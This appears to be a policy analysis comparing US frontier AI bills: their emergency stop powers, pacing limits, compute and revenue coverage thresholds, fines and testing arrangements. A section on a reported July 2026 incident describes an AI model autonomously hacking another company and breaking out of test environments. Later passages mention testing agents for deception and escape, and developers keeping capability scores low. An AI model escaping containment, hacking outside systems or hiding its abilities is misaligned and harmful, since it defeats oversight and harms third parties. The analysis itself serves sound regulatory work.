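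Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the July bill lets AI companies do the cost-benefit analysis for a high-risk release, even though they have a strong incentive to release. The group credited the bill with giving the government a way to halt deployment. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the July text, similarly describes a "visibility bill at heart" with "a big stick attached", referring to section 8.

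### How the emergency stop works

Section 8 lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power covers development and internal use as well as release, so the secretary can act before the public has the model. An order can also be narrow. For example, it could let hospitals keep using a model while cutting off anonymous accounts, or suspend the model only until the developer installs a particular safeguard.

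The secretary must begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days.

The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to decide. The provisional order lapses at the 45-day limit or seven days after that decision, whichever comes first. If the developer applies on day 10, the decision may come on day 40, which leaves the secretary five days to issue a final order. If it applies on day 1, the decision may come on day 31, and the provisional order would then lapse on day 38.

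A final order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. A developer can ask the secretary to lift an order, and the secretary must answer within 14 days.

The deadlines put pressure on the government too. The secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in effect, and cannot issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts have materially changed. An official who misses the deadline by a day may have to let a dangerous model run. Letting a judge grant a short extension for good reason would remove that risk with little burden on the developer.

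Except on constitutional grounds, a developer cannot challenge a provisional order in court until a final order has replaced it. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., can then hear a challenge, but filing one does not suspend the order. A developer with a good defense could therefore lose more than six weeks of sales before a judge considered it.

Section 8 would also limit the president. The executive branch could lawfully restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through this section, and a developer could sue over any restriction that bypassed it. The clause does not cover restrictions on other grounds, so officials could still try to justify one by citing a less urgent danger or a different law.

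Under the July bill, section 8 does not apply if an auditor finds that a developer's precautions are poor but no catastrophe is impending. The auditor can recommend changes and report the developer's response, and the Commerce Department can order another assessment, but the model can stay on sale. Trahan's November revision responds to this kind of case by adding a power to block dangerous models.

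### Federal standards and a power to block

The SAFE AI Act would intervene earlier. Its sponsors released their discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators working inside the AI companies would test each model before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

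Unlike MONITOR, SAFE does not require a license, but a shortage of staff could have much the same effect. If government evaluators must test a model before anyone uses it, a company has to wait until an evaluator is available. The sponsors could shorten the wait by letting evaluators test intermediate versions of the model during training. Evaluators would still need to test the finished model, because late training can change its behavior.

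The sponsors want civil penalties for ordinary violations and emergency orders for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Representative Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, said companies should be able to show they have "done their homework" before their most powerful systems go into wide use. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so a victim could seek compensation whether or not an official had tried to block the model.

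Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month wait before most of SAFE's measures take effect its biggest problem, given the speed of AI progress. Some delay is hard to avoid, because the government has to write standards and hire evaluators. But a duty to report incidents or to admit existing CAISI staff needs less preparation, so Congress could bring such duties into force sooner.

The Senate leaders' September proposal also included a power to stop models, but it relied on a duty of care for everyday precautions, so a company would have had to decide for itself what reasonable care required. Without mandatory tests, the government would have needed another way to learn that a model was dangerous, which may be why the senators considered letting the Commerce Secretary ask for proof of precautions. Stan reported that the proposal would also override state AI laws.

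### Limits on the pace of development

SAFE is the only one of the three current bills that would regulate how fast a company's models improve. It would let CAISI require a company to set and obey limits on the growth of its models' capabilities or on the inputs to their development. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research and development.

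The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then help build the next ones faster. A company can do this without releasing anything, so a rule that applies only at release would not cover it. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

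A limit on inputs is easier to check than a limit on capabilities, because inspectors can count chips and computing hours. But better methods let a company get more from the same hardware. If CAISI let a company double its training compute each year while improved methods made each operation three times as useful, the company's effective compute would grow sixfold in one year and 36-fold in two. CAISI would have to tighten the limit as methods improved, which would require knowing about methods that companies keep secret.

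A limit on capabilities avoids that calculation, but CAISI would have to choose which capabilities to measure. If it measured only the length of the programming tasks a model could finish, a company could stay within the limit while its model became much better at designing experiments. CAISI could instead set a standard for human oversight, such as requiring a person to approve each large training run. That approval would mean little if the person had 500 proposals to read in a day, so CAISI would also have to specify how much attention each one needs.

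The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes four options and recommends starting with the one that takes the least effort, a temporary pause on improving the capabilities of frontier models, including those that companies use internally. The group thinks the government could impose pacing with almost no preparation, though preparation would make it more effective and less costly. If it is right, Congress does not need to wait 18 months for every part of SAFE's pacing authority. It could authorize simple limits immediately and leave the more elaborate ones until CAISI has the staff to design them.

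### Internal use and the July 2026 incident

The case for regulating models before release became more concrete in July 2026. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that the Lieu and Moran bill followed an "unprecedented" cyber incident in which an OpenAI model carried out a hack autonomously. Jacobs later justified SAFE by pointing to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

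S. 2938's deployment ban applies when a developer gives outsiders access to a model, so it would not have covered this escape. The bill's testing duty would have helped somewhat. It applies to a company that takes steps to start a training run, so the Energy Department could have requested and tested the model before the incident. But the bill does not require companies to report incidents, even though its definition of a loss-of-control scenario would easily cover this one.

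The July FRONTIER text is stronger on reporting. It counts loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, and the developer must report such incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. The developer must also tell the department whether the incident involved internal use. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

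It is less certain whether the secretary could have stopped the model under section 8. The bill covers autonomous cyberattacks, but the risk must also reach its threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A hack that cost another company $20 million would not meet that standard by itself. The secretary would have to find a foreseeable risk that the model's next attack would be far worse.

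SAFE's rule on internal use looks like the best answer to the incident, but testing a model before internal use does not prevent it from escaping during the test. The developer needs a secure environment before the evaluators start, and for a very capable model it may also need one during training. The 2024 model act addressed this by making protection against escape a factor in the training permit. SAFE's safety standards could serve the same purpose if they covered test environments and applied from the start of training.

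The liability clause would also matter here because it covers unintended actions against third parties, and another company whose systems a model had broken into would be an obvious claimant. MONITOR requires approval before release, which is too late for an escape during testing. The shutdown powers in the Lieu and Moran bill let the government respond after an escape, but they do not replace a duty to contain the model.

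### Later changes and open weights

A model often changes after its release. Its developer may train it further, connect it to new tools or publish its weights. S. 2938 and the July FRONTIER Act differ considerably on these points, and the table compares how each applies from training onward.

| Moment | S. 2938 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer takes part in the program and supplies materials on request | Large developers register; emergency orders can halt development |
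| Internal use | Same duties, with no ban on use | Large developers report on risks about every three months; emergency orders can halt use |
| Release | Banned unless the developer is taking part | Developer publishes a report by release day |
| Later modification | Anyone who substantially modifies a covered model becomes a covered developer | Developer publishes a new report after a substantial modification |
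| Open weights | Publication counts as deployment | Publishing the weights of an existing model can count as a substantial modification |

Under FRONTIER, a new feature counts as a substantial modification only if it changes how the model is deployed significantly enough to call for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. This partly addresses the complaint that, under the 2024 act, a change as small as a new button might need a new permit. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write more precise criteria. S. 2938 does not define "substantially modifies", so a company that retrains someone else's model for its own customers could not be sure whether it had become a covered developer.

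Emergency orders under FRONTIER also cover modified copies of a model, including versions that a developer has compressed or merged with another model. Unless the secretary decides otherwise, the orders also cover later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. This prevents a developer from escaping an order by making a near-copy under a different name.

But an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It does not bind a stranger who downloaded the weights before the order and works alone. Even if the law bound such people, officials would have to find them, and some would be abroad. For open models, a stop power is therefore useful mainly before publication. The secretary could use section 8 at that stage, but only if someone had warned the department in time.

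The six-month audits and quarterly risk reports might not give that warning. A company could finish training a model in February, publish its weights in March, between two reports, and file its transparency report the same day. This possibility is the strongest case for a fixed waiting period. Congress could impose one on open releases alone, because a company that keeps the weights can still withdraw access later.

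### One model under four bills

Suppose each bill became law on July 1, 2027, and a very large developer finished training a model on February 1, 2029. The developer wants its own engineers to use the model from February 5 and customers to use it from March 1. It does not know that the model can give serious help with a biological weapon.

S. 2938 would have required the Energy Department to open its program by September 29, 2027. The company can start using the model internally on February 5. If the department asks for the weights on February 10 and gets them, the company can probably start selling access on March 1, even if the tests are still running. When the tests reveal the danger, the department sends a report and recommends precautions, but it cannot order the company to withdraw the model. If the company refuses to hand over the weights, it owes at least $19 million by the end of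 February, before making any sales.

Under the **July FRONTIER Act**, the company can again start internal use on February 5, and it publishes its risk report on March 1 as sales begin. Its auditor discovers the danger on March 10 and must refer it to the Commerce Secretary by March 13. The secretary issues a provisional order on March 15, when customers have had the model for two weeks. The company asks for a hearing on March 25, the last possible day, and the secretary has until April 24 to decide. The provisional order expires on April 29. If the secretary issues a final order on April 27, it lasts until July 26 unless the secretary renews it.

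Most of SAFE would have come into force on January 1, 2029, a month before training ends. Government evaluators have to test the model before the engineers use it. If they start on February 1 and take three weeks, the period Green-Lowe assumed for a full test, internal use cannot begin until February 22. If they find the danger, the secretary can block the release before March 1. If the company had finished training in the summer of 2028, the government would have had its emergency powers but few of the others.

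**MONITOR.** The company applies for approval on February 5 and may not release the model until it gets an answer. If the regulator took the 60 days that the 2024 model act allowed for each permit, it would answer on April 6. A harmless model would then reach customers 36 days late, and the dangerous one would never reach them, provided the auditors found the problem the company had missed.

The example depends on when someone discovers the danger. If nobody had noticed it until June, the model would have been approved under MONITOR, and FRONTIER's stop power would have been more useful. A bill that requires approval therefore also needs a stop power for dangers that appear later, and all three current bills contain one.

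### What a violation would cost

A daily fine deters a company only if it exceeds what the company expects to gain from breaking the rule. If a release earns an extra *g* dollars a day in profit, and the government has a probability *p* of collecting a daily fine of *f* dollars, breaking the rule is profitable when *g* > *p* × *f*. With a 50% chance of collection, a fine of $1 million a day deters only violations worth less than $500,000 a day.

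The last column of the table shows the annual revenue of a company whose average daily revenue equals the fine.

| Violation | Penalty | Annual revenue equal to the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Operating without registration under the July FRONTIER Act | $10,000 a day | $3.65 million |
| Refusing to participate, or deploying anyway, under S. 2938 | At least $1 million a day | $365 million |
| Breaking FRONTIER's reporting or audit rules | Up to $1 million a day for each violation | $365 million |
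| Defying a FRONTIER emergency order | Up to $10 million a day for each violation | $3.65 billion |
| Defying a shutdown order under the Lieu and Moran bill | Up to $20 million a day | $7.3 billion |

S. 2938 sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day, so a court could fine a rich company much more, though the bill gives no guidance on how much more. FRONTIER sets a maximum fine for each violation, however much the company earned, but a court could impose a small fine for a minor reporting error.

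FRONTIER's definitions suggest that its ordinary fines are low for the biggest companies. A developer enters its top category only if its revenue over three years exceeds $5 billion, or about $4.6 million a day. If a new model would increase sales by 20% for a company at that threshold, each day of delay would cost it about $900,000 in revenue, close to the maximum ordinary fine of $1 million. A company with revenue of $100 million a day and the same expected increase would lose $20 million a day. The $1 million fine would be minor for that company, and even the $10 million fine for defying an emergency order would be only half of the lost revenue.

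These figures overstate the loss somewhat. Customers may keep paying for the old model while they wait, and some new sales will only be delayed. The company also saves the cost of running the new model. But the loss could be larger if a competitor releases a model during the delay, because customers who switch may not come back.

FRONTIER backs its fines with injunctions and prison terms. If a company violates an emergency order, the Attorney General can ask a federal court for an injunction, and the court must grant it once the government proves the violation. A company that ignored the injunction would be in contempt of court. Anyone who willfully violates an emergency order also faces up to ten years in prison, a deterrent that does not weaken as the company's revenue grows. S. 2938 has no injunction clause or prison terms, and it does not specify who would bring a case. Adding an injunction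 clause would strengthen its enforcement more than doubling the fine would.

Delay is expensive enough that even a company that intends to obey the law has reason to fight over deadlines. For the company that loses $20 million a day, a 45-day provisional order would cost $900 million in delayed or lost sales, and a review that ran 60 days past the planned release date would cost $1.2 billion. The company can avoid part of the second cost by applying earlier, but it cannot plan for an emergency order. Congress could reduce the cost of reviews by paying for more evaluators. Twenty more, at $500,000 a year each, would cost $10 million a year, and if they shortened one such review by a single day, they would save the company $20 million.

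## Deciding which models and developers are covered

A company faces audits, tests and delays only if the law covers it. Most of the federal bills start from a compute threshold of 10^26 training operations. Some then sort developers by revenue and spending, and one 2026 Senate bill bases coverage on a model's capabilities instead.

### Where the bills draw the line

S. 2938, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Congress, has the simplest rule. As introduced, it covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. It makes no exception for small companies or specialized systems, so a weather model above that threshold would go through the same testing program as a chatbot. The Romney bill, introduced nine months earlier, uses the same threshold but adds conditions on the type of model, including broad capability.

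The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, covers only general-purpose models. This spares the weather model, but it also leaves out a model trained solely on virus genomes, however much compute went into it. The bill then sorts developers into three tiers:

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations.
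- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months.
- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the same period.

Only about five companies would be in the top tier, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

The sponsors changed these thresholds considerably over the summer. Their June draft set the threshold for a large developer at $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, Roll Call reported. A well-funded lab with no product could therefore have trained frontier models without any obligations under the draft. *Congress moves at tech pace* called the reliance on revenue the "Ilya loophole", presumably after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars before it had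 a product. The July bill removed the revenue condition from the lowest tier but kept one in the other two.

The Center for AI Policy's two model acts use other criteria in addition to compute. A high benchmark score can move a model into the permit tiers of the 2024 act, and the 2025 act exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training.

Anthropic's October draft sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, lower than any of the bills. The venture capitalist David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The cost of a training run suggests that he is at least partly right. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so 10^25 operations take about 7 million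 chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that costs $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. A run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million. But the European Union's AI Act already uses the 10^25 threshold to presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The backlash that led Anthropic to promise a revision, as Stanciuc reported, was about the power to stop models, so the compute threshold may survive.

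Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act (S. 5061) defines a frontier model by its capabilities, according to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, and can cover a system that combines several models. The bill has no fixed compute threshold. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency a covered model's weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026).

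SAFE's sponsors say it would regulate "frontier labs" and is "built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs). MONITOR's approval requirement applies to advanced models. Where coverage begins matters more in these two bills than in FRONTIER, because covering a harmless model by mistake could delay its release. In FRONTIER's lowest tier, the same mistake would mean some paperwork for the developer.

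### Three invented developers

Suppose three companies have each trained one general-purpose model. Alder used 3 × 10^26 operations, and in the past 36 months it took in $200 million and spent $2 billion on AI development. Birch used 2 × 10^26 operations and spent $5 billion, but has no revenue because it uses its model only internally. Cedar used 8 × 10^25 operations and took in $20 billion.

The table assumes that each bill is law and that its starting dates have passed.

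| Duty | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938: take part in government testing | Yes | Yes | No |
| FRONTIER: report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | No |
| FRONTIER: publish a report when releasing a model | Yes | Only if it releases one | No |
| FRONTIER: publish a safety framework, register, and hire a yearly compliance auditor | Yes | No | No |
| FRONTIER: send regular summaries of the risks of internal use | Yes | No | No |
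| FRONTIER: hire an independent verification organization | No | No | No |
| FRONTIER: obey emergency orders | Yes | Yes | No |

The July bill closed the loophole only partly. A large developer must meet both the revenue and the spending conditions, so a company with no revenue, such as Birch, stays in the lowest tier even if it spends $50 billion. Birch therefore never has to report on the risks of internal use, even though it uses its model only internally. If it released the model, its report would have to list the risk assessments carried out under its safety framework, but developers in the lowest tier do not need a framework. The report could give Birch's contact details, the release date and the languages the model supports, and no risk assessments.

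Congress could fix this by dropping the revenue condition from the middle tier. Birch would then have the same duties as Alder, while a university that trained a large model on a small budget would stay in the lowest tier. Changing "both" to "either" would be worse, because a retailer with $60 million in sales that trained one model above the compute line would become a large developer, whatever it spent on AI.

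Alder has to publish a framework and pay an auditor to check that the company follows it. But only companies in the top tier need an independent verification organization to judge whether the framework itself is adequate. To reach that tier, Alder would have to increase its revenue 25-fold and its spending fivefold, though its model may be as dangerous as those of the companies already in it.

Nothing in the table applies to Cedar, not even the emergency orders. FRONTIER defines a catastrophic risk as one that arises from a frontier developer's frontier model, so the Commerce Secretary could not issue an order against Cedar under section 8 even if Cedar's model were helping someone build a weapon. The bill counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward a model's training total, so the Secretary could use section 8 against Cedar if it trained the model for just over 2 × 10^25 more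 operations. This gives a company in Cedar's position an obvious reason to stop training just below the threshold, at 9.9 × 10^25 operations.

All three models would be above the threshold in Anthropic's draft. Coverage under the Warner bill would depend on what each model can do, and Cedar's might well be the most capable.

FRONTIER's definitions have other gaps that a drafter can easily close. The bill adds affiliates' revenue and spending to the developer's own, which should stop a company from splitting itself up to stay small. But it defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a subsidiary that the developer owns directly, so Alder could sell its products through one and report almost no revenue. The usual legal phrase, "directly or indirectly", would fix this.

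A newly qualified developer also has 90 days to comply. If Alder became a large developer on February 1, it would have until May 2 to publish its framework, and it could release a new model in April without one.

### Who can move the line

Under S. 2938, the Energy Secretary can propose a new definition of an advanced AI system, but it takes effect only if Congress approves it by joint resolution. That is about as hard as passing a new law, since both chambers have to pass the resolution and the president has to sign it or Congress has to override a veto. The requirement protects companies from a regulator who wants to expand the program, but it also means the training compute threshold will probably stay at 10^26 operations for the program's full seven years.

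FRONTIER gives more power to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who can raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but cannot lower them. The under secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years, and changes take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, calls this rulemaking authority "narrow". *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the under secretary's inability to lower thresholds.

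The limit could also conflict with the bill's instructions for setting thresholds. The under secretary is supposed to set each threshold to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, allowing for advances in algorithms and hardware. If better algorithms made a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations dangerous, those instructions would call for a lower threshold, which the bill does not permit.

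There is a reasonable case for letting thresholds only rise. As chips get cheaper, more companies will train models above 10^26 operations, and many of those models will be ordinary by then. A startup can also plan around a threshold that will never drop. But an under secretary who disliked the law could raise the compute threshold to 10^28 and release most developers from it. Someone would then have to persuade a court that the new threshold violated the bill's criteria, and a later under secretary could not lower it again without Congress.

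A compromise would let the regulator lower the compute threshold as far as 10^25 while keeping the spending thresholds that protect small companies from the heavier duties. Congress could keep a check on the regulator by reversing the default in S. 2938, so that a new threshold takes effect after a few months unless Congress rejects it. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, takes another approach and requires a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California carries out the law to affect AI governance in the rest of the country.

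### Why training compute is becoming a worse guide

A compute threshold works if models trained with more operations are usually more dangerous. This was a fair assumption when developers improved their models mainly by making training runs bigger, but it has become weaker since.

The first is algorithmic progress. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If a capability needs *C* operations today and the requirement halves every *h* months, it falls to a threshold *T* after

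months = *h* × log2(*C* ÷ *T*)

A capability that needs exactly 10^26 operations today is therefore at the threshold, and any improvement in efficiency would put it below. The table shows how long other capabilities would take to fall below the threshold, and how soon the first would also fall below Anthropic's lower threshold.

| Change in compute needed | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
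|---|---|---|---|
| From 3 × 10^26 to 10^26 | 8 months | 13 months | 22 months |
| From 10^27 to 10^26 | 17 months | 27 months | 47 months |
| From 10^26 to 10^25 | 17 months | 27 months | 47 months |

At the middle rate, a developer could match Alder's model without crossing the compute threshold in about 13 months. FRONTIER's two-year review and 180-day delay add up to about 30 months. By then, a capability that once needed 10^26 operations would need about 7 × 10^24. Over the seven years of S. 2938's program, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of more than 1,000 if the trend held.

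These figures are rough because the estimate behind them comes from models released up to 2023 and measures how well they predict text, not how well they can hack a company. It also predates the heavy use of AI in AI research, which could speed up the search for efficient methods. Cedar still matters, because if its methods are a year ahead of Birch's, its 8 × 10^25 operations are equivalent to about 2.3 × 10^26 of Birch's, and it probably has the better model.

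Developers can also stay below the compute threshold through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The smaller model picks up much of the stronger one's ability. Suppose a model with one trillion parameters writes five trillion tokens of training text. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 10^25 operations. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on that text takes another 1.5 × 10^25. Even if a law counted both steps, the total would be only a quarter of the threshold. FRONTIER does not specify whether the first step counts.

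Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, has changed how developers spend their compute. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses OpenAI's o1 as its main example. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason before it answered, and the model did far better than others at mathematics and programming. OpenAI released it in September 2024, just before California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that relied on a threshold of 10^26 operations. A much smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many frontier models at these tasks, though it was almost certainly below the threshold. Developers used to spend about 99% of their training compute on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. By mid-2025, observers put the later stages at 10% to 20% of training compute.

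Models like o1 also perform better when they use more compute to produce an answer, so some of their ability comes from compute spent after training, which FRONTIER does not count. S. 2938 is confusing because it defines "computing power" to include the power used to run models. But it covers only systems "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, so the better reading is that only training compute counts.

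Counting the compute used to run a model would not work well, because a model could reach the threshold just by being popular. A model with 200 billion parameters needs about 4 × 10^11 operations for each token it produces, so a service that produced a trillion tokens a day would use 10^26 operations in 250 days. A limit on the compute available for a single task would track ability better, but the developer of an open model cannot control how much compute other people use for each task.

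Even the training total is hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count compute twice when a run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, and whether to count compute spent on an experimental technique that added nothing. If a model's successful run took 9 × 10^25 operations and a crash wasted another 2 × 10^25, the model would exceed a 10^26 threshold only if the wasted compute counted. States with the same threshold could answer these questions differently, so a model could be a frontier model in one state but not another.

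FRONTIER counts the operations used in the original training run along with those used in any later changes that a developer makes to an existing model. A startup that spends $500 adapting an open model that someone else trained with 2 × 10^26 operations might therefore count as a frontier developer. The sponsors probably did not intend this, and they could exclude anyone whose own contribution is below, say, 10^25 operations.

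### The case for regulating companies

In a joint paper, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan conclude that the law should cover large AI developers rather than particular models. Their sample rule would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

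They argue partly on practical grounds that legislators can more easily track which companies lead the field than how those companies train their models, and that the list of leading companies changes more slowly. A high spending threshold also exempts startups and lets a small regulator concentrate on the few firms where its attention matters most.

They also argue that many risks do not come from any single model. A company might protect a valuable algorithm poorly, allowing a foreign government to steal it and build its own powerful model. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Or it might have one model that is a very capable agent but weak in biology, and a less capable model that can explain how to make a pathogen. The two could be dangerous together even if each is fairly safe alone. A law that regulates one model at a time would miss all of these risks.

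Ball and Ramakrishnan take financial regulation as their precedent because they think regulating an AI company is more like regulating a bank than regulating medicines. A bank's products change constantly, and a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank as a whole. It makes sense to regulate medicines one by one because a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

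They reject rules aimed at particular uses of AI as the main alternative. If a model learned during training to deceive people, a customer cannot detect this and may be the person deceived. Use-based laws can also be very broad. They argue that a 2025 Texas bill might have required a small business to complete an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm would decide who saw the ad.

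The argument for regulating the risks of a whole company is stronger than the argument for using spending to decide which companies are covered. Once a law covers a company, it makes sense to look at its security, staff and internal use of models as well as the models themselves, and FRONTIER's safety frameworks already do some of this. But algorithmic progress lowers the cost of developing a dangerous model as well as the compute it needs. If the compute needed halves every eight months, a model that costs $1 billion to develop today could cost about $100 million in 27 months, even if chips did not get any cheaper. The leading companies would still be above the spending threshold, but a company two years behind them could have today's most dangerous capabilities and be exempt.

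Alder is a smaller example of the problem. It spent $2 billion over three years, an average of about $667 million a year, so it could stay below the sample trigger every year even though it used the most training compute of the three developers. Birch averaged $1.67 billion a year, so it would exceed the trigger in at least some years. Whether Cedar is covered would depend on how much of its $20 billion in revenue it spent on general-purpose AI.

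One advantage of the sample rule over FRONTIER is that it includes planned spending, so it would cover a new company that raised $5 billion in January and intended to spend it that year. FRONTIER would not count the company as large until it had spent $1 billion and earned more than $50 million. But the sample rule applies only to research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of broad, humanlike ability, and lawyers could argue at length about a company's aim. FRONTIER counts all spending on AI development, whatever its purpose and however the company's accountants classify it.

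Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law could use a model's properties to decide which companies to cover and then regulate the whole company. FRONTIER comes close to this, using a compute threshold for entry and financial thresholds for the heavier duties. But it requires a company to exceed every threshold at once, and a company falls below the compute threshold if its model is efficient, or below the financial thresholds if it has no sales.

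### The case for capability triggers

The most direct approach is to cover models that can do something dangerous. If a model can plan a serious cyberattack, the harm to the victim depends little on whether training took 10^25 or 10^27 operations. This kind of capability trigger would not go out of date as training became more efficient, and it could cover Cedar on the day its model became dangerous. It could also cover a group of small models working together, as the Warner bill's definition does.

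Ball and Ramakrishnan object that such a trigger rewards ignorance, because a company that owes duties only once it knows its model is dangerous has a reason not to investigate, or not to write down what it finds. The public currently depends on these companies for much of what it knows about AI risks. Dangerous abilities can also appear partway through training, when they are hardest to measure, and people still disagree about which abilities are dangerous enough to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan think finding this out should be one of the main purposes of regulation, so the law should not have to wait for the answer before it applies to anyone.

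The 2024 model act partly answers the first objection. A developer in its second tier must test its models every month, so it cannot avoid the permit tier by not testing. The developer might still try to keep its scores low, and the design works only if the tests can detect the abilities in question. But under this design the compute threshold only has to identify models worth testing, and if it wrongly includes a harmless developer, that developer only has to pay for a test.

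Congress could combine the approaches to cover all three invented companies. Any developer above 10^25 operations would have to test its model for a short list of dangerous abilities, and would take on the heavier duties if the model showed them. A developer that spent more than $1 billion in 36 months would have those duties regardless of the test results. Alder and Birch would have the heavier duties because of their spending, and Cedar would at least have to test. A startup with a $14 million training run would also have to test, so the combination would not fully answer Sacks's objection. But if the startup's model showed none of the dangerous abilities, it would not need a framework, an auditor or anyone's permission to release the model.

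## Deciding who does the testing

S. 2938 and SAFE assign government employees to examine a covered company's models and precautions. FRONTIER and MONITOR give this job to independent verification organizations (IVOs), and FRONTIER also requires companies in its middle tier to hire an ordinary auditor.

For now, companies mostly test their own models. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) states that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they selected, which overlooks CAISI's voluntary tests. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked Senate leaders to make audits mandatory and independent. They also wanted outsiders to examine models before internal use as well as release.

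### Government testers

The best argument for government testing is that some tests require classified knowledge. To find out whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which of its answers are correct, and a private tester without a clearance can check them only against published material. The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it already employs people who could do the classified part of S. 2938's program. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* adds that the department has some of the world's most capable supercomputers.

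The rest of the program suits the department less well. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, the program would also collect data on the erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and "healthy labor markets". Weapons physicists have no special insight into whether a model will put people out of work. Congress could leave those subjects to agencies that already study them, so the Energy Department would need fewer new staff.

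SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies. An evaluator who works there every day can test a model while it is still in training, question the engineers and notice when a team quietly drops a precaution. The final test should also go faster, because the evaluator already knows the company's systems.

Resident evaluators may come to see things the way the company does, or hope to work there. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which also stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, normally limits them to seven years at one plant. AI evaluators should probably move much sooner, since an AI company can offer them several times a government salary. Congress could also extend the 2024 model act's employment limits to them. But a ban on anyone who had worked at a frontier lab in the past three years would exclude many of the people who know how to test these models. The government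 would lose less expertise by making evaluators wait a year or two before joining a company they had inspected.

In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed combining government and private testing. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, would write safety standards. The government and private groups would both test models continuously against them, and independent auditors would confirm that companies complied. Cantwell published principles rather than a bill, and left the penalties for later negotiation. Her proposal is still a considerable change from the bill she co-sponsored earlier in the year with Senator Todd Young, which directed CAISI to develop voluntary testing standards.

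A committee aide said that tests of whether a model can help with biological or nuclear weapons might need national security experts, while a private tester might be good at finding out whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. This division seems right as a starting point, because research on deception is mostly public and a private tester loses little by lacking a security clearance.

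### How FRONTIER would license an IVO

The IVO model comes from Fathom, a nonprofit. One of its originators wrote in the Washington Examiner article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that states from California to Connecticut were already considering it through bills, studies and pilot projects. Fathom argues that a statute should not fix one testing method, because the science changes too quickly. It wants the government to license several competing organizations, let them improve their methods, and revoke the licenses of those that do poor work.

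The July text of FRONTIER, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, turns this into a procedure:

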